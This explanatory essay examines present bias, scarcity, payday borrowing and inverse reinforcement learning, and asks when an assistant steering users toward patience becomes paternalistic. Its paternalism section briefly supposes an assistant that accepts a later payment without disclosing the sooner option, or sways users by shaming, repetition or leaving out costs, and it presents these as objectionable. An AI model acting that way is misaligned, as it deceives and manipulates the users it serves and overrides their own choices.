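Suppose her β is 0.7, and the choice between $500 and $650 is still a year away. The $650 is now worth about $78 more to her than the $500, as the earlier table showed, but she will take the $500 when the time comes. If she foresees this, she should be willing to pay up to that much today for an arrangement that locks in the $650. Economists call someone who foresees her own present bias *sophisticated*.

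A *naive* person with the same β expects to stick to her plan, so she wouldn't pay anything for the arrangement. A year later she takes the $500. She can be naive even if she knows she has some present bias. If she thinks her β is 0.85, she wrongly predicts that she will wait.

John explains in *When Commitment Fails* that people who realise they are inconsistent will pay for devices that remove tempting options, although these can backfire. In *Present-Bias, Procrastination and Deadlines in a Field Experiment*, Bisin and Hyndman (2019) found robust demand for self-imposed deadlines among students who had to finish tasks by a fixed date. A student who sets herself a deadline probably expects to procrastinate, but one who sets none may either be good at keeping to her plans or be naive about her tendency to procrastinate.

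She may also want to keep the option of taking the $500. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance of an emergency next year that would cost her an extra $1,000 if she didn't have the $500. Discounted to today, the expected cost of $100 is 0.7 × 0.95 × $100, or $66.50, which offsets most of the $78. She could be fully aware of her present bias and still refuse to pay more than about $12 to lock in the larger sum.

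### Getting the sum wrong

Miscalculation can look like present bias. Enke, Graeber and Oprea showed this with a task that involved no delays, in which $50 shrinks by 4% at a time. The correct answers are $48 after one step, about $31 after 12 and less than $2 after 84.

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, gave 500 people both this task and matching choices about delayed money, in random order. When the money was delayed, the yearly discount rate that people's answers implied fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year of delay. In the task without delays, it fell by 4.8 points for every twelve steps, or 86% as much. People who undervalued the shrunken payments also tended to undervalue the delayed ones (correlation 0.34).

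Enke and colleagues then asked another 645 people how sure they were that each answer reflected what the delayed money was really worth to them, and repeated some of the questions. Participants expressed some doubt about 75% of their answers and gave a different answer to 60% of the repeated questions. Among confident, consistent answers, the fall in the discount rate was a tenth as steep as among the rest. The researchers conclude that errors account for at least 90% of the fall.

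People who feel sure of their answers may differ from doubters in other ways, but the same link appeared when the researchers compared each person's more and less certain answers. When they made the questions harder, for example by writing $40 as (4×8/2)+(8×9/2)−12 and setting a 25-second limit, participants' answers became more hyperbolic. Most of the choices about delay were hypothetical, but an experiment with real food-delivery vouchers gave similar results.

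This is strong evidence about why people's discount rates fall as the delay grows. It doesn't explain why people discount at all, so it can't show that a user who wants 30% more to wait a year has made a mistake. It also doesn't replace present bias as an explanation, because people became more patient when both payments were delayed by the same amount, and Enke and colleagues found that this change was unrelated to how uncertain people were.

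Errors of this kind can also make people too patient. Doubtful participants were less patient than confident ones over short delays but more patient over long ones. If an assistant showed a doubtful user the arithmetic, she might become more willing to wait two months for a larger payment and less willing to wait seven years.

### Too little money and too narrow a focus

In 2012, Anuj Shah, Sendhil Mullainathan and Eldar Shafir proposed that having too little of anything makes people concentrate on whatever is most pressing and neglect the rest. Researchers call this tunnelling. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity* gives the example of someone who takes a payday loan without noticing its high interest rate. Scarcity theory also holds that coping with a shortage leaves people less mental capacity for everything else, which its supporters call a bandwidth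 tax.

Shah and his co-authors tested the theory with games. In one, similar to *Angry Birds*, they randomly gave "poor" players three shots a level and "rich" players fifteen. Some players could borrow extra shots, but each one took two from their total budget. Poor players aimed more carefully and scored more points per shot. But those who could borrow did so heavily, and they did worse than those who couldn't.

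These players had no rent to pay and no reason to fear that later rounds wouldn't happen, so their borrowing was a mistake by the standards of the game. Differences in character can't explain it, because chance decided who was poor.

Another team later failed to reproduce the first of the five experiments, so Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir, in *An exercise in self-replication*, repeated all of them with roughly 900 to 1,500 participants each. Nine of their 13 original results held up, two were much weaker and two failed. The following results come from the first two experiments:

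| Result | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on an attention test after a word game | Poor 45, rich 53 | Poor 44, rich 42 |
| Points per shot, when players couldn't borrow | Poor 2.31, rich 1.67 | Poor 2.42, rich 1.91 |
| Shots borrowed, as a share of the budget | Poor 24%, rich 2% | Poor 20%, rich 3% |
| Correlation between poor players' aiming time and later borrowing | 0.34 | −0.01 |

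The replication did not support the idea that scarcity tires the mind. Poor players did slightly better than rich ones on the attention test. Shah and colleagues suggest that the rich players may have been more tired because they had many more guesses to make in the word game.

Overborrowing, on the other hand, is a solid result. Players with three shots predictably borrowed more than players with fifteen, but they also scored worse when they could borrow, as they had in the original experiment. The reason is now less certain. In the original experiment, poor players who took more care over their shots borrowed more afterwards, which suggested that concentrating on the current round made them neglect later ones. That correlation disappeared in the larger sample.

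The evidence that poverty impairs thinking outside such games is mixed. The Last Word on Nothing's *An Empirical Audit* describes an attempt to replicate a range of scarcity studies. Leif Nelson, one of the researchers, concluded that just thinking about scarcity has little effect on people's cognitive abilities. His team didn't try to repeat any of the original field studies, so its results are weak evidence about people who really are short of money. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier meta-analysis that put the effect of scarcity at between 0.29 and 0.58 of a standard deviation, with education accounting for much of the pattern. Carvalho, Meier and Wang found no such effect around payday.

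Ruggeri and colleagues found no significant difference between income groups in how steeply they discount the future. If scarcity made people much worse at thinking ahead, poorer people would probably also discount more steeply. An assistant therefore has little reason to assume that a poor user reasons badly, and better reason to mention next month's bills, which anyone busy with this month's could overlook.

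### Expectations that are out of date or wrong

The user who distrusts a reliable bank because her relatives broke their promises is making a mistake that better information could correct. It is much less clear how often a hard childhood leaves people with beliefs like hers. An influential 2011 study linked childhood poverty to the financial decisions adults make under threat. According to PsyPost, Joe Gladstone, Meredith Lehman and Mallory Decker ran a preregistered replication and interpreted their results as a challenge to the theory behind the study, at least as a guide to how people differ when reminded of death. They suggested that a person's present finances, among other things, might matter more. The replication and the weak correlation between family income and children's discounting are reasons not to infer much from a user's background alone.

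Mistaken beliefs about borrowing are easier to study, because researchers can compare what borrowers expect with what they then do. In *Are High-Interest Loans Predatory?*, Allcott, Kim and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,205 customers as they took out payday loans at 41 shops in Indiana. On average, the customers estimated a 70% chance that they would borrow from a payday lender again within eight weeks. In the comparison group, which the researchers offered no reward, 74% did.

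Borrowers who had taken three or fewer loans from the lender in the previous six months, about a quarter of the sample, underestimated their chance of borrowing again by 20 percentage points. More experienced borrowers predicted correctly on average. They may have learned from experience, or people who kept borrowing more often than they expected may have stopped borrowing.

Allcott and colleagues had also told 103 people with expertise in payday lending or behavioural economics that the true figure was about 70%, and asked them to guess what borrowers would predict. The experts guessed 40% on average, so they were much further off about the borrowers than the borrowers were about themselves.

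Information seems to help inexperienced borrowers. Allcott and colleagues cite an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse in which first-time borrowers took out fewer loans after learning about the fees and the likelihood of repeat borrowing.

### What borrowers would pay to stop

Most of the borrowers foresaw that they would borrow again, but they may not have been happy about it. Allcott and colleagues offered them a choice between a $100 reward for staying free of payday debt for eight weeks and various guaranteed sums. On average, borrowers thought the reward would lower their chance of borrowing from 70% to 50%.

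A borrower who trusted her future decisions would value this offer at about $40. She expects to avoid borrowing 30% of the time anyway, and collecting the $100 reward in those cases is worth $30. In another 20% of cases, she expects the reward to persuade her to give up a loan she would otherwise have taken. Such a loan is worth between $0 and $100 to her, so she gains about $50 on average by taking the reward instead, which adds $10.

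The borrowers valued the offer at $52, or 30% more. The extra $12 suggests that they wanted to borrow less in future than they expected to. It may well understate how much they wanted this, because the reward was uncertain and they disliked risk (they valued a coin flip for $100 at only $42).

From these answers, Allcott and colleagues estimate that the borrowers' average β was between 0.74 and 0.83, and that the borrowers believed it was between 0.76 and 0.87. The borrowers were therefore almost fully aware of their present bias, which was strong enough on its own to make some of them take the $500.

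They were much worse at predicting how well the reward would work. They expected it to reduce borrowing by 20 percentage points, but it reduced borrowing by about four. Only 44% of the $100 gift cards were claimed, so some borrowers may have forgotten the offer. Allcott and colleagues' estimates of β depend on borrowers having reported their expectations honestly. If borrowers actually believed the reward would have only half the effect they stated, the β they expected of themselves would be about 0.54.

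Allcott and colleagues then used their estimates to model three kinds of regulation. Banning payday loans and tightening limits on loan size both made borrowers worse off. Limits on repeat borrowing helped in some versions of the model, because they made people repay sooner, as they had wanted to. With loans capped at $500, present-biased borrowers still got 89% to 96% of the benefit a perfectly consistent borrower would get.

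These conclusions assume that what counts is the plan a borrower makes in advance, not what she wants when the loan falls due. If her later wishes counted for more, most restrictions would look worse. The model also leaves out mistakes other than present bias and poor forecasting, so a borrower who never notices the fee may be worse off than the model implies.

### A real need and a mistake in the same person

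Of the borrowers in Indiana, 54% said they would "very much" like extra motivation to avoid payday debt, and only 10% said they wouldn't like it at all. Yet the borrowers tended to think that restrictions on repeat borrowing would be bad for them. These answers are compatible. A borrower may renew her loan one fortnight because her car has broken down, and the next because she has spent the money on something she regrets. A rule against renewing would have prevented the second renewal, but it would also have left her without a car.

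Present bias and a real need can also affect the same choice. Suppose a user with a β of 0.7 would have to take out a $500 payday loan if she waited for the $650. The loan would cost her $75 if she could repay it after two weeks, so waiting would still leave her $75 ahead. She takes the $500 anyway, a mistake that costs her $75. An adviser who didn't know about the loan would put the cost at $150.

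If she needed the loan for four weeks, she would gain nothing by waiting. She would be just as present-biased and make the same choice, perhaps without thinking about the fees, but it would be the right one. An assistant that correctly diagnosed her bias and talked her into waiting would not help her, and if she needed the loan for six weeks, it would leave her $75 worse off.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a habit must be good for someone because we can explain where it comes from. The foraging animal's rule is to choose whichever option yields more per unit of time. Someone who followed it would take $500 in one month over $650 in two, because the first pays $500 a month and the second $325. The rule suits an animal that can start looking for its next meal as soon as it has finished this one. If the user will get the offer only once and has no pressing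 need for the money, following the rule saves her a month's wait but costs her $150.

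## Whether a person's choices can reveal the cause

Suppose two users, Dora and Pam, each choose $500 now over $650 in a year. Both have a δ of 0.95. Dora thinks there is only a 70% chance that this payer keeps its promises, whatever the date. Pam is sure the money would come, but she has a β of 0.7. She had planned to wait and will regret not waiting. Dora's choice is sensible given her beliefs, while Pam's is a mistake by her own standards.

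An assistant that sees only the choice can't tell rational impatience from present bias, and asking more questions of the same kind won't help. Dora's doubt and Pam's bias each reduce the value she places on every later payment by 30%, so on the same day they will give identical answers to any questionnaire about sums and dates, and both will show the same preference reversal.

Dora and Pam behave differently once something other than the sums and dates changes. If a bank guaranteed the $650, it would be worth $617.50 to Dora and she would wait, but Pam would still take the $500. Their choices can also differ as time passes. Suppose each says today that she would rather have $650 in two years than $500 in one. A year later, the payer brings $500 in cash and offers each the choice of taking it or waiting another year for $650. If seeing the cash convinces Dora that the payer will keep promises,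 she waits as planned, while Pam takes the $500.

### What machines can infer from behaviour

Computer scientists have studied a general version of this problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program is designed to infer what someone wants from what they do, which requires some account of how the person turns wants into actions.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and contains all her biases. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. A user who takes the $500 may want money soon and plan well, or want the larger sum and plan badly. She may even want to be as poor as possible and consistently choose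 the opposite of what she wants. Watching her in more situations doesn't rule out any of these explanations, because for each reward function there is a planner that fits everything she does.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation fails as well. One very simple explanation is that she wants nothing and just acts as she does. Reversing any sensible account of her gives another that is almost as simple as the original, in which she wants the opposite and always does the opposite of what would get it. They also argue, less convincingly, that a sensible account must be more complicated than the silly ones. Human judgements about bias are complicated, but so is human behaviour, and a sensible account might still be the shortest way to generate it.

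An observer therefore needs assumptions that don't come from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and think people must share many of them, since we often agree about who is being irrational. In their example, Alice stays in a poker hand against Bob. She may want to win, and expect to because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Knowing how she reached the decision would show which explanation is right. If Alice is human, so would seeing what she does when she knows Bob's cards, given the assumptions we ordinarily make about people.

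An assistant can safely assume that its user doesn't want to be poor, but it still has to choose between plausible explanations such as Dora's and Pam's. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that compares explanations of this kind. It considers many possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs and how they discount, and calculates which would probably have acted as the observed person did. In their examples, someone walks through a small town to find lunch. One walker heads for a vegetarian café but passes a doughnut shop and goes in, perhaps because she gave in to temptation. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnut shop. She may have foreseen the temptation, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

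Evans and colleagues then gave the program three walks by one person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the long route. A program that ignored time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. The full program estimated a 59% chance that she preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same walks, 54% thought she preferred the café, but with a margin of error of seven points, this is weak support for the program's answer. Agreement with onlookers also doesn't prove that the program is right.

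People's prior knowledge of the walker made a clearer difference. Those who knew that she had accurate information, and had seen her favour the café before, rated temptation as the best explanation for her choosing doughnuts. Those who knew neither of these things were more inclined to explain the choice by ignorance or taste. An assistant that knows nothing about the payer has just as little reason to conclude that temptation is the cause.

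Knowing exactly how someone discounts isn't enough either. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which joining a gym lowers a person's satisfaction by 1 unit, exercising one step later lowers it by 16, and the benefit a step after that raises it by 30. She divides anything t steps away by 1 + t. Before joining, she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once at the gym, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

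If she foresaw this, she would never join, and her behaviour would look the same as that of someone who gets nothing out of exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour generally reveals too little about such a person's goals to identify what she should do. It also isn't obvious what "should" means here, because her plan conflicts with her later wish and an observer has to decide which counts.

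Inference from behaviour can still be useful despite these proofs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the methods that economists and computer scientists use, lists the problem among the main challenges for both fields. It also describes a system for Google Maps that learned drivers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Assuming that drivers choose sensibly does little harm, because most of them want to arrive soon and know roughly how to. With impatience, however, whether the person is choosing sensibly is what the assistant has to determine.

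Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove that a person's choices sometimes cannot reveal their cause, however many an observer sees. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, but may perceive some results wrongly. Suppose a user overlooks 30% of the promises that a payer keeps. If the payer keeps 90% of its promises, she will behave exactly like an accurate user whose payer keeps 63%. An observer who sees only choices can do no better than chance at telling the two users apart, and programs that Biechy and colleagues trained on up to 800 choices from each simulated user were right 50% of the time. An observer who also saw the results could learn which user was which. For an assistant, a record of which promises the payer kept may therefore be more useful than a longer history of the user's choices.

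Biechy and colleagues also let the observer interfere by making an option fail. Simulated users with confirmation bias, who explain away evidence against what they believe, kept choosing the failing option, while accurate users gave up on it. This separated the two groups fairly reliably within 16 to 27 rounds, but in theory it can't identify a user who overlooks kept promises. Biechy and colleagues consider so many forced failures far too disruptive for real people, and say that nobody should be allowed to fabricate results. Their model shows the value of changing one thing and seeing what the person does, though it isn't about present bias. Guaranteeing a payment is a much kinder change than forcing a failure.

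*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes instead that developers who train language models on people's choices between possible answers give less weight to choices made in settings where bias is likely. This makes sense if the developers know which settings those are. If they did this for every impatient choice, they would give less weight to Dora's choice, which she had good reason to make, as well as to Pam's mistake.

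### Stationarity, time consistency and time invariance

Economists often ask people about near and distant payments on the same day, find a preference reversal, and conclude that these people will abandon their plans. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, shows that this conclusion depends on an extra assumption. Consider three questions, each asking for the smallest later sum that a person would wait for:

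- A, asked today: $100 now, or more in one week?
- B, asked today: $100 in four weeks, or more in five?
- C, asked in four weeks: $100 now, or more in one week?

Her preferences are *stationary* if her answers to A and B match, so that only the sums and the delay between them matter. They are *time-consistent* if her answers to B and C match. Those two questions concern the same payments on the same dates, so matching answers mean she does what she planned. Her preferences are *time-invariant* if her answers to A and C match, meaning that she answers the same question the same way whenever she is asked. If any two of these properties hold, so does the third.

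A preference reversal is a difference between A and B. It implies a broken plan only if A and C match, which researchers had mostly taken for granted. Dora, Pam and a third person, Carla, who has an unexpected bill in the fourth week, each have just one of the three properties:

| Person | A | B | C | What holds | Students with this pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora, who doubts the payer until the money appears | $143 | $100.10 | $100.10 | Time consistency | 8 of 117; 1 of 59 |
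| Pam, who is present-biased | $143 | $100.10 | $143 | Time invariance | 3 of 117; 5 of 59 |
| Carla, who is short of cash in week four | $100.10 | $100.10 | $143 | Stationarity | 18 of 117; 10 of 59 |

The last column comes from two experiments that Halevy ran with first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. In the second, the later questions came after five weeks instead of four. The students had to attend class every week, so collecting a later payment was no trouble. Each count is the number of students whose answers differed in the same places and directions as in the table, though usually by only a few dollars. About a third of the students gave the same answer to all three questions.

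The same-day test was poor at predicting who would change their mind. In the larger experiment, 22 students looked present-biased on the first day, but eight of them kept exactly to their plans. Of the 37 who later became less willing to wait than they had planned, 18 had shown no reversal on the first day.

Only three of the 117 students had Pam's pattern, but this doesn't mean present bias is rare. Someone can be both present-biased and short of cash, and 24 students had none of the three properties. The measurements are also noisy. If answers a dollar apart count as the same, the share of students who kept to their plans rises from 48% to 60%.

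Across the two experiments, 95 students changed their answers, and 59 of them moved toward the sooner payment. Neither experiment alone was large enough to show a clear lean, but chance would produce a lean as strong as the combined one only about once in 40 tries. A shortage of cash probably explains part of the lean. In the larger experiment, 25 students refused every later sum, up to $110, in at least one list where they could have $100 immediately. Only four of them gave the same answers to A and C.

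Stationarity matters less than its prominence in economics suggests. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz writes that time consistency has some intuitive appeal but stationarity has none. Someone who needs money for a wedding in June may be willing to wait from April to May for a little more, but not from May to July. Her preferences aren't stationary, but she may stick to them as the dates approach.

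### Observations that separate the causes

If a guarantee makes the user willing to wait, doubt was at least part of the reason she was unwilling before. If it doesn't, she may be short of money or present-biased, or she may not believe the guarantee. The best evidence that trust matters is that children waited longer for a reliable researcher, but there is less evidence for adults. Some of Halevy's students made their first choices a week after their classmates, and had seen some of those classmates receive money. Their average answers did not differ significantly from those of the students who went first, perhaps because few students doubted that their own university would pay.

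But seeing the payments may have made the same-day test more informative. Among the students who went first, 52% of those with stationary answers kept to their plans, compared with 33% of the rest, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Among those who had seen classmates receive money, the figures were 68% and 27%. We would expect this if the payments removed doubts that had been producing reversals like Dora's.

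Nobody can borrow or save finished work, so the experiments in which people did less than they had planned are better evidence of present bias than most choices about money. Halevy is less convinced because participants made their plans in a laboratory but revised them online, and the plan and the revision had different chances of counting. When the researchers made those chances equal in a follow-up, people departed clearly from their plans only at high interest rates. Cassidy adds that people's free time can vary from week to week as much as their cash does.

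If a user takes the $500 two days before payday but would choose to wait if asked two days after it, the user was probably short of cash before payday. The timing reveals little about why, because, as the payday studies showed, a present-biased person may run out of money early and look biased only then.

A person's answers about the payment and her bills are easy to collect and bear directly on the cause. Dora can say that she sees a 70% chance of the payer paying, and Pam that she is sure of the money. But such answers are also easy to invent afterwards, and someone who wants the money now has a motive to judge the payer unreliable. It is better to ask before mentioning the offer, and to ask about things that someone could check, such as the date and size of the next bill.

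Expectations about income matter too. Cassidy cites a study in Iceland by Attila Ambrus and colleagues, in which adjusting for participants' expected income growth removed all of their apparent present bias. She points out that present-biased people might also have the most optimistic expectations, in which case the correction would also remove real bias.

**Her own earlier plan.** Pam differs from Dora most clearly when she abandons a plan without having learned anything new. Of these observations, this one is closest to the definition of present bias, but a single broken plan proves little. Cassidy notes that the person may have broken it simply because they had less cash than when they made it. In a study she cites by Xavier Giné and colleagues, people who looked present-biased on one day were later more likely to shift toward the sooner payment, which suggests that some of them really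 were present-biased. But people who shifted toward the later payment were more likely to have had an unexpected rise in income.

Several broken plans are more informative than one, because surprises should sometimes lead a person to choose the sooner reward and sometimes the later one. If she had changed five plans because of surprises, and each surprise was equally likely to favour either reward, the chance that all five changes favoured the sooner one would be about 3%.

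People can also become less patient in general. Holloway (2024), in *Essays on Human Behavior*, surveyed people seven times over 12 weeks and found that they grew more impatient. This drift could explain nearly three quarters of the inconsistency between their earlier and later choices. An observer can separate drift from present bias by asking again, on the later date, about distant payments. Pam would still be patient about them, unlike someone whose patience had declined overall.

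If someone accepts a free commitment that locks in the later payment, she probably expects to be tempted, though she may have other reasons, such as keeping the money away from relatives. Refusal is harder to interpret, because people who don't recognize their bias or have an unstable income may refuse too. Take-up also varies widely. Halevy cites one study in which 35% of workers chose a pay scheme that held them to their plans, and another in which 11% of smokers who were offered a savings account to help them quit accepted it.

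Suppose 40% of present-biased users and 10% of other users would accept a commitment, and an assistant starts with a 50% probability that a user is present-biased. Acceptance raises that probability to 80%, but refusal lowers it only to 40%.

The table sets out what each cause predicts if it is the only one at work:

| Observation | Doubt about the payer | Shortage of cash | Present bias | Strength of the evidence |
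|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone trustworthy guarantees the payment | Waits | Still takes the $500 | Still takes the $500 | Good for children, weak for adults |
| She plans work and later revises the plan | Keeps to it | Keeps to it | Does less than she planned | Moderate; Halevy disputes the method |
| Payday has passed | No change | More willing to wait | No change, or looks more patient | Weak: small effects, two readings |
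| She says how likely payment is and what she owes | Gives a low chance | Names a bill | Mentions neither | Weak: she may be making excuses |
| The date of an earlier plan arrives, with no news | Waits as planned | Changes only if her cash has changed | Takes the sooner payment | Moderate over several plans, weak for one |
| She can lock in the later payment for free | Little interest | Refuses, to keep cash within reach | Accepts if she foresees the temptation | Moderate if she accepts, weak if she refuses |

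Some causes don't fit these columns. A user who expects to die soon would behave like Dora on most of these tests, but a guarantee wouldn't change her mind unless the money could go to someone she cares about. A user who has misjudged the return might change her answer after seeing it calculated.

### When two causes act together

The causes can also combine. Suppose a user thinks there is an 85% chance of payment and has a β of 0.85. Either doubt or present bias alone would reduce the value of the $650 to her to about $525, so she would wait. Together they reduce it to about $446, so she takes the $500.

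A woman takes $500 today rather than wait for an 85% chance of $650. If a bank guaranteed the $650, she would wait, and an observer might conclude that she had been sensibly cautious all along. She would also wait if she had committed in advance to her long-run plan, and an observer might then conclude that she was present-biased. Removing either the risk or the present bias changes her decision, so neither is the only cause. By her own long-run standards, the 85% chance of $650 is still worth more than $500 today, so taking the $500 is a mistake. The guarantee would prevent this mistake without showing the observer that she was prone to it.

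## When steering people toward patience is paternalistic, and when it harms them

An assistant with good evidence that a user is present-biased still has to decide how it may respond. It could point out that waiting earns her 30%, or it could accept the later $650 for her without mentioning that she could have $500 now. Either might leave her $150 better off, but most people would object only to the second.

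What they object to is usually called paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for a paternalistic act: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she hasn't consented to it, and whoever does it acts only because they believe it is good for her. If any condition fails, the act may still be wrong, but it isn't paternalistic. For example, a payer who holds back the $500 to help his own cash flow isn't being paternalistic, and neither is a bank that locks up a customer's savings at her request.

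Nudges don't fit this definition well, because they leave every option open. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition that also covers interfering with how a person makes a decision. By that definition, an assistant that mentions the $500 only at the end of a long paragraph about the benefits of saving is paternalistic, even though she could still take the money. The broader definition suits advice better, because an assistant can seldom forbid anything but can sway a decision in many ways.

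Informing her isn't paternalistic under either definition, because she still decides for herself. Recommending the $650 isn't paternalistic either if she has asked for a recommendation. Persuasion is harder to classify. An unsolicited argument for waiting may be tiresome, but it works only if she finds it convincing. Persuasion becomes steering when it would work even if the reasons were bad, as when the assistant repeats itself until she gives in, makes her feel ashamed or leaves out the cost of her payday loan.

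*Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes soft paternalists as accepting paternalism only when a person's choice wasn't substantially voluntary. If a user believes a false report, they could stop the user long enough to correct it. Hard paternalists would sometimes override even an informed choice. Present bias is an awkward case for soft paternalists. Pam had planned to wait, she knows that the money is safe, and nobody is pressing her to take the $500. Her choice looks voluntary unless we count temptation as a kind of pressure.

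### Her own ends or the adviser's

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend a mild paternalism that removes no options and aims to "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) compares a good nudge to a GPS device, whose makers claim to know the route better than the driver but let the driver choose the destination. He calls this paternalism about means, not ends.

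If a user is saving for a course next year but keeps dipping into the money, helping her wait is paternalism about means, because she has already chosen the goal. The user who wants the $500 for her choir's last tour has a different goal, and pushing her to wait for the $650 replaces it with a larger bank balance.

With impatience, it is often hard to tell means from ends. How much a consistently impatient user cares about next year is one of her ends, so steering her toward waiting replaces that end with another. Steering a present-biased user toward waiting may serve her ends, because she takes the $500 against her own plan.

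Applied to a single user, the argument for steering has four premises:

1. She is making an error when she takes the $500.
2. Her own considered judgement favours waiting.
3. The adviser can tell that both of these are true.
4. Steering leaves her better off than leaving her alone.

Sunstein thinks many real cases easily satisfy the standard. One of his characters, Edna, wants to join her employer's pension plan but hasn't got around to it, and is glad when the employer enrols her automatically. Another, Ted, wants to give up smoking and is glad when the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets finally make him quit. To show that people like Ted are common, Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issue, large or small. About 70% said yes and 22% said no. But the question covered eating, smoking, drinking and saving together, so someone who said yes may have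 had only eating in mind, and may not have wanted help with saving.

Mary is a harder case because she prefers whichever health plan her insurer enrols her in, cheap or expensive. Sunstein accepts that his standard can't be used to choose between the two plans, only to rule out a plan she would dislike. To go further, he says, one has to look directly at her welfare, or at what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice.

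### Whether there is a patient self to serve

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, dispute that every impatient person has a considered judgement for an adviser to find. They argue that behavioural economists treat departures from conventional rational choice as mistakes, then try to reconstruct what the person would have preferred had she reasoned correctly. This approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Infante et al. see no psychological basis for supposing that such an agent exists or has stable preferences of its own.

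A user may take the $500 when offered it, but wait if the offer also states that taking the money now means getting nothing later. Both versions are true and she understands both, so she has made no mistake that could be corrected to reveal which choice is really hers. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* explains that economists can't both insist that what is good for her doesn't depend on the wording and let her choices decide what is good for her.

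Sunstein replies that his argument doesn't depend on a hidden self. He says that in many ordinary cases people know what they want, but a lack of information or a behavioural bias keeps them from getting it. When they have no prior preference, he asks whether they approve of the result afterwards. Sugden (2017), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, objects that the book switches between two readings of its own standard. The first applies to people who admit they have a self-control problem. Sugden agrees that the standard works for them but thinks there are few of them. The second relies on latent preferences, which Sugden calls "psychologically ungrounded" in a passage that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*.

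This objection is much stronger against steering a user who has never said what she wants than against steering Pam. Pam made a plan, so nobody has to imagine what an inner Pam would want. The objection still has some force in her case, because the plan was also a choice she made in a particular setting, when the money was a long way off. Her later regret is some reason to give the plan more weight.

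In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to judge welfare from choices without assuming any hidden preferences. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if she sometimes chooses it when both are available and never chooses the other. By this test, the user with a β of 0.7 and a δ of 0.95 is better off waiting for $800 than taking $500, but better off taking $500 than waiting for $510. For sums between about $526 and $752, she would choose to wait if both payments were still in the future, but would take the $500 if she could have it now, so neither option counts as better. That includes the $650 offer and any other offer where her present bias changes her choice.

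Bernheim and Rangel would let an observer discard a person's choice if there is independent evidence that she misunderstood her options. That helps with a user who misread the date. But an observer who discards every choice of immediate money as biased is assuming the bias instead of finding independent evidence for it.

*Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* accepts that people construct their preferences when they face a choice, and defends a different standard for judging when someone has chosen badly. Such a standard seems necessary, since we can surely say that a tenant who lost her home because she mislaid a form has done badly, without asking what a perfectly rational version of her would have preferred. But the less an adviser relies on the person's own judgement, the closer he comes to replacing her goals with his own.

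### What the adviser would have to know

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, economists critical of nudging, grant for the sake of argument that people have true preferences and fail to act on them. An adviser would still need to know what those preferences are, how strong the bias is, what the person already does to counter it, how her biases interact and how much people differ.

Steering a user toward patience is particularly risky when another bias or a precaution already partly offsets her present bias. She might also be too trusting, and feel sure of being paid when the real chance is 70%. If an assistant corrects only her present bias, she gives up $500 to wait for a payment worth $455 on average. Or if she has already asked her sister to look after her savings, an extra push to save could leave her short of cash for the rent.

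Defenders of nudging reply that an adviser doesn't need to know all this about each person, because anyone the nudge doesn't suit can ignore it. *Misconceptions about nudges* adds that reminders, warnings and labels strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves. That is a good defence of reminders, but it is less convincing for defaults, which often work because people don't get around to changing them.

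How well an opt-out protects people depends on who uses it. Suppose an assistant makes waiting the default for 100 users who would otherwise take the $500. Each user who was making a mistake gains $150, and each user who then has to carry a $500 payday loan for the year loses $1,800. If nobody opts out, the default does more good than harm only if at least 93 of the 100 were making a mistake. If nine in ten of the borrowers opt out, 55 is enough. An opt-out therefore lets an adviser set the default while knowing less about each user, but only if the people with the most to lose notice the default and reject it.

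### Automatic pensions

Automatic enrolment in a pension is probably the most widespread nudge toward patience. The employer pays part of each worker's wages into a pension unless she opts out. This reliably raises pension savings, but a worker who borrows to replace that pay may end up no richer.

In *Borrowing to Save?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2020) studied civilian staff of the US Army. Those hired from August 2010 onward paid 3% of their income into the pension unless they opted out or chose another rate, while earlier hires had to opt in. The researchers linked payroll records to credit reports and compared 26,802 people hired in the year after the change with 32,072 hired in the year before.

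*Does Pension Automatic Enrollment Increase Debt?* (Beshears, Blakstad and colleagues, 2024) has a stronger design. About 160,000 British employers with 2 to 29 staff had to start automatic enrolment on dates that depended on the last two digits of a payroll tax number. Those digits are effectively random, so the researchers could compare workers who were enrolled earlier with similar workers who were enrolled later.

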